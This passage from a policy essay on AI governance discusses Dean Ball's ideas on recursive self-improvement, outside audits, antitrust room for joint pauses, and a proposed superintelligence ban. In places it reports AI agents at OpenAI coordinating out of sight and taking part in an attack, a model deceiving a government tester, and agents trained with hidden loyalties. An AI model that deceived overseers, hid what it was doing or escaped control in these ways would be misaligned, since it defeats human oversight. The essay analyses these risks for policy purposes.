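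Ball imagined a lab with 1,000 researchers, 800 of them looking for ways to make existing methods more efficient and 200 looking for new methods. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that human researchers make a lab's computing about four times as productive each year. If AI agents helped the 800, the yearly gain might rise to 40 times, though Ball thought this unlikely. It might only double to eight times, or rise by a fifth to 4.8 times, if people had already found most of the useful improvements. Models were still poor at coming up with research ideas, but a person with a good idea could have many agents test it.

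Ball compared two possible results to sports cars. One car goes from 200 to 300 miles an hour, and a bystander barely notices the difference. The other teaches itself to fly and builds its own controls. Its human drivers can explain what it did but did not do the work themselves. The second result matters more for loss of control, because a lab would be relying on a system that no person had designed, and perhaps on safety tools that AI had also built.

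In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball estimated timescales for these possibilities. In the cautious case, noticeably better models might appear every one or two months instead of every three or four. In the extreme case, labs might reach superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years of automating their research in earnest. He considered both "live possibilities." A commenter from the AI Futures Project replied that AI was probably speeding up research by less than 50 percent at the time, and that dramatic change would come only when AI could do all of the research.

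Ball complained that the country relied mostly on "faith in the frontier labs." No rule required a lab to test or explain an AI system that another AI system had engineered. He still opposed setting such standards, partly because better AI would soon change what a good standard could require. Instead, he wanted outsiders to check that labs kept their own promises. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already covered risks from models that companies used internally, and both mentioned loss of control, but neither provided for outside checks of this kind.

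He compared this to a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors. The public would see the company's reported income but could not tell whether it was true. He estimated that a real audit costs a public company less than 0.1 percent of its revenue on average.

On the day Ball published Part I, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that it said had helped to build itself. Within 24 hours The Midas Project, an AI safety group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Ball took no side because he was advising an organisation that was writing a report on the law. He complained that without a trusted body to settle the question, people could only argue about it on the internet.

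In February Ball called loss of control one of the "plausible risks posed by AI research automation," but in May he left it out of his definition of catastrophic risk. In June he again proposed audits that would cover recursive self-improvement. The inconsistency would matter in a statute, because a legal definition determines what companies must report and what auditors may inspect. If Congress adopted Ball's May definition, auditors might have to check whether a lab's model could help a terrorist without having the authority to check whether the lab could still shut the model down.

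### A slowdown that antitrust law would allow

By June, Ball thought that many of the most important decisions would concern how labs used models internally. He told The Cognitive Revolution that government regulation "is triggered by public release." He overlooked what he had written about SB 53 in February, but he described federal policy fairly. The executive order of 2 June, for example, sets no date for showing the government a model that a lab uses only to build its successor.

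Ball doubted that recursive self-improvement would bring a sudden leap. He said labs had used their models to improve later ones since at least GPT-4, and that history is usually more continuous than people expect. But he thought even a 10 or 20 percent chance of a leap justified planning for one. He wanted labs to decide in advance what evidence would show that a leap was under way and how they would respond. He described the feeling inside the labs as "we're, like, not quite sure that we really have a plan," along with some doubt about whether they would follow it.

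The labs could respond by slowing down together. Ball was "pretty skeptical" of this but wanted the option to be available. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to let their models design new ones for three months, regulators might treat them as a cartel. Ball therefore liked the idea of a no-action letter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal competition regulator. The FTC would publicly state that it would not punish companies for coordinating for a few narrowly defined safety reasons.

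Ball's figures from February help to explain why a lab would hesitate to pause alone. If a rival's computing becomes four times as productive each year, then in three months it becomes 4^(1/4), or about 1.41, times as productive. The faster progress is, the more a pause costs:

| Yearly gain in Ball's essay | Rival's gain during a three-month pause |
|---|---|
| 4 times, with human researchers | 41% |
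| 4.8 times, if AI agents help a little | 48% |
| 8 times, if they double the rate | 68% |
| 40 times, in the case he thought unlikely | 151% |

At the first of these rates, OpenAI would have lost only about 4 percent from its 11-day pause in September. A lab would therefore find it hardest to stop alone when AI was improving fastest, which is also when safety advocates would most want it to stop. A joint pause would solve much of this problem.

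The letter would bind only the FTC, so the Justice Department or unhappy customers could still sue. It would not make any company join, and a lab that stayed out would gain the most. Ball also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse for hurting customers. He accused Anthropic of doing this by deliberately degrading some of Fable's answers, and said it would be "wildly anti-competitive" for a group of labs to agree to do the same. The letter would therefore have to specify the permitted reasons and activities. For example, it could allow a joint pause in automated research but no agreement on prices or on the quality of existing products.

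### What Ball and Hammond have said since July

Ball joined OpenAI in the month of the attack. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, he said he expected cybersecurity incidents to get worse "in severity, scale, and speed" and that much of frontier AI governance "will be built in a state of crisis," according to The Harvard Crimson. That prediction is in tension with his preference for waiting. In May he told sceptics of the state to write modest rules before a disaster led others to write harsh ones, and this advice applies equally to disasters that start inside a lab.

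Most of his lecture was about a slower way of losing control. Ball attacked a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments. He said people who believed this had overestimated how fast it would happen, since they would have expected today's AI to put many more people out of work. But he conceded that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window." In that case people would hand over control voluntarily, without any AI agent needing to disobey, so auditors who looked only for broken rules would find nothing wrong.

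When Hammond announced his think tank's Super Intelligence team in November, he defined super intelligence as "highly persistent, goal-directed agents" that exceed human experts, and noted that today's systems can work in large teams for weeks. He did not mention the attack, but his description closely matches the model in Patel's account, which OpenAI had trained to persist and cooperate. In this case, the qualities that would make agents useful also made them hard to contain. That is evidence against the assumption in Hammond's 2023 scenario that control gets easier as models improve, although the scenario's most powerful models are still years away.

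Hammond's warning about AI agents with "secret loyalties" shows that misuse and loss of control can overlap. Suppose an employee at a lab secretly trains an agent to send government files to a foreign power. The agent would be acting against the wishes of the agency officials who use it while doing what the employee trained it to do. Checks on the agency's customers or staff would miss this, and only tests of the agent itself or of how the lab trained it might find it. The Manhattan Project that Hammond proposed in 2023, with disconnected government data centres, would have guarded against loss of control more directly than the testing and disclosure he favoured a year later.

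### The bill to ban superintelligence

People who think superintelligence would probably escape human control want the government to stop labs from building it. In late September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the R Street Institute, which opposes it, the bill would pause AI development indefinitely, set up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and impose prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. It would also require the administration to seek international agreements on AI safety.

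A ban would cover the gap that worries safety advocates, because it would apply while a lab is still developing a model. It would also give the state much more power than any recent proposal by Hammond or Ball. To enforce it, officials would have to know what every large data centre was training and distinguish forbidden research from ordinary work. Ball fears a government that keeps the most powerful AI for itself, and a department that controlled all advanced development would be well placed to do that.

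In R Street's attack on the bill, Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call it authoritarian and warn that it would damage economic growth, national security and free speech. They cite a projection that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI between 2025 and 2032. They also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself, because over the summer he proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies and that a wealth fund pay out their profits, and restricting those companies would leave less profit to share. Ball had raised the same conflict in June, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that a popular social programme paid for by AI would make it harder to restrict the labs for safety.

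This is a good argument against Sanders's package, but it has little bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous. Someone who believes that the labs may kill everyone would happily give up the profits. A stronger objection is that a ban in one country would not stop research in others. The bill's remedy is to seek international agreements, but an American pause could begin long before other countries agreed to any.

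### The abundance movement and the pace of AI

Pethokoukis found "techno-panic" in the abundance movement, but it isn't clear which of its leading writers, if any, want a permanent ban. In the summary of his argument, he attributes calls for such a ban to people "across the political spectrum" without naming anyone. Writers close to the movement disagree mostly about whether to slow AI down.

In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) wants to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement." He wrote it after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. Coxon had written that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives," according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). He told NPR that AI was improving very quickly and that nobody yet knew how to control it safely, or whether they would work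 this out in time if the race continued.

Yglesias gave reasons for listening to people like Coxon, though he did not try to convert sceptics. He said it is normal to expect a superior non-human intelligence to be dangerous. He admitted that the people who devoted their careers to this worry years ago were eccentric, but said many of them also foresaw how fast AI would advance and became rich by acting on that forecast. He asked sceptics to explain why the danger isn't real instead of calling those people weird. He said Coxon's resignation attracted more attention than years of warnings because most people assume that anyone who really believed AI was so dangerous would refuse to build it, and Coxon had acted accordingly.

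Noahpinion, the newsletter of the economics writer Noah Smith, published the Institute for Progress's views on how seriously to take recursive self-improvement. In his introduction, Smith explained "pacing," the deliberate slowing of AI development, which the big labs have promoted. A slowdown might allow time to secure biology labs and improve alignment, but Smith had not taken a side. Supporters of abundance could argue that pacing gives protective technology time to catch up, though it would also delay the cheaper energy and faster science that they want from AI.

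Pethokoukis favours continued progress. In *FP! Week In Review #43*, Pethokoukis (2026) says he had doubted that government would do much to delay AI, partly because of political polarisation, competition with China and the Trump administration's inability to organise a major governance effort. But by early August he thought that fear of self-improving AI might bring about a slowdown. He doesn't seem to object to every kind of oversight. The title of Pethokoukis (2026), *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, expresses his preference much as Ball might, since a company that gets a bad report can still decide for itself what to release.

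### How far the narrow measures reach

A small change in the law could extend incident reporting to loss of control. SB 53 generally counts a loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. If the law had required OpenAI to report the first signs of trouble in May, Hugging Face might have had two months to strengthen its defences. But a company can report only what it notices, and Patel writes that people at OpenAI remained largely unaware of the scale of what was happening.

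Whistleblower protection has the same weakness. An engineer who found the agents' message board could warn the authorities, but SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. Lawmakers could extend them to everyone at a lab, which would help people who know of hidden dangers. But Coxon's main worry was that companies are racing ahead without knowing how to control AI, and that was already public.

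Audits could do more, because an auditor can test whether a lab would notice misbehaving agents. For example, an auditor could plant agents that harmlessly break a rule and measure how long the staff take to find them. But yearly audits would be too infrequent. If better models arrive every one or two months, as in Ball's cautious case, six to twelve generations would pass between audits. Auditors would also need the right to choose what they examine, since METR and Redwood's investigation left out the takeover inside OpenAI. And they would need secure systems of their own, because Mythos 5 deceived an outsider during a test by a government AI safety institute.

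None of these three measures stops a lab that decides to continue. How much this matters depends on how likely a disaster is, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. If the race to self-improvement had a 10 percent chance of ending in an irreversible disaster, and narrow measures halved that chance, the remaining risk would be 5 percent, and many people would accept a long pause to avoid it. If the chance started at 0.1 percent, the same measures would leave 0.05 percent, and a ban might do more harm than good.

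The answer also depends on whether serious failures come with warnings. OpenAI's agents showed warning signs for two months, and the company changed its practices after an attack that did limited damage. Ball's preference for learning from mistakes works well in such cases. Safety advocates fear a system capable enough to hide its behaviour until nobody can stop it, in which case there might be nothing to report or for an auditor to find. Ball's closest proposal to a remedy is that labs agree in advance on what evidence would make them stop, and that they be legally free to stop together. He called for such triggers in June but did not name any.
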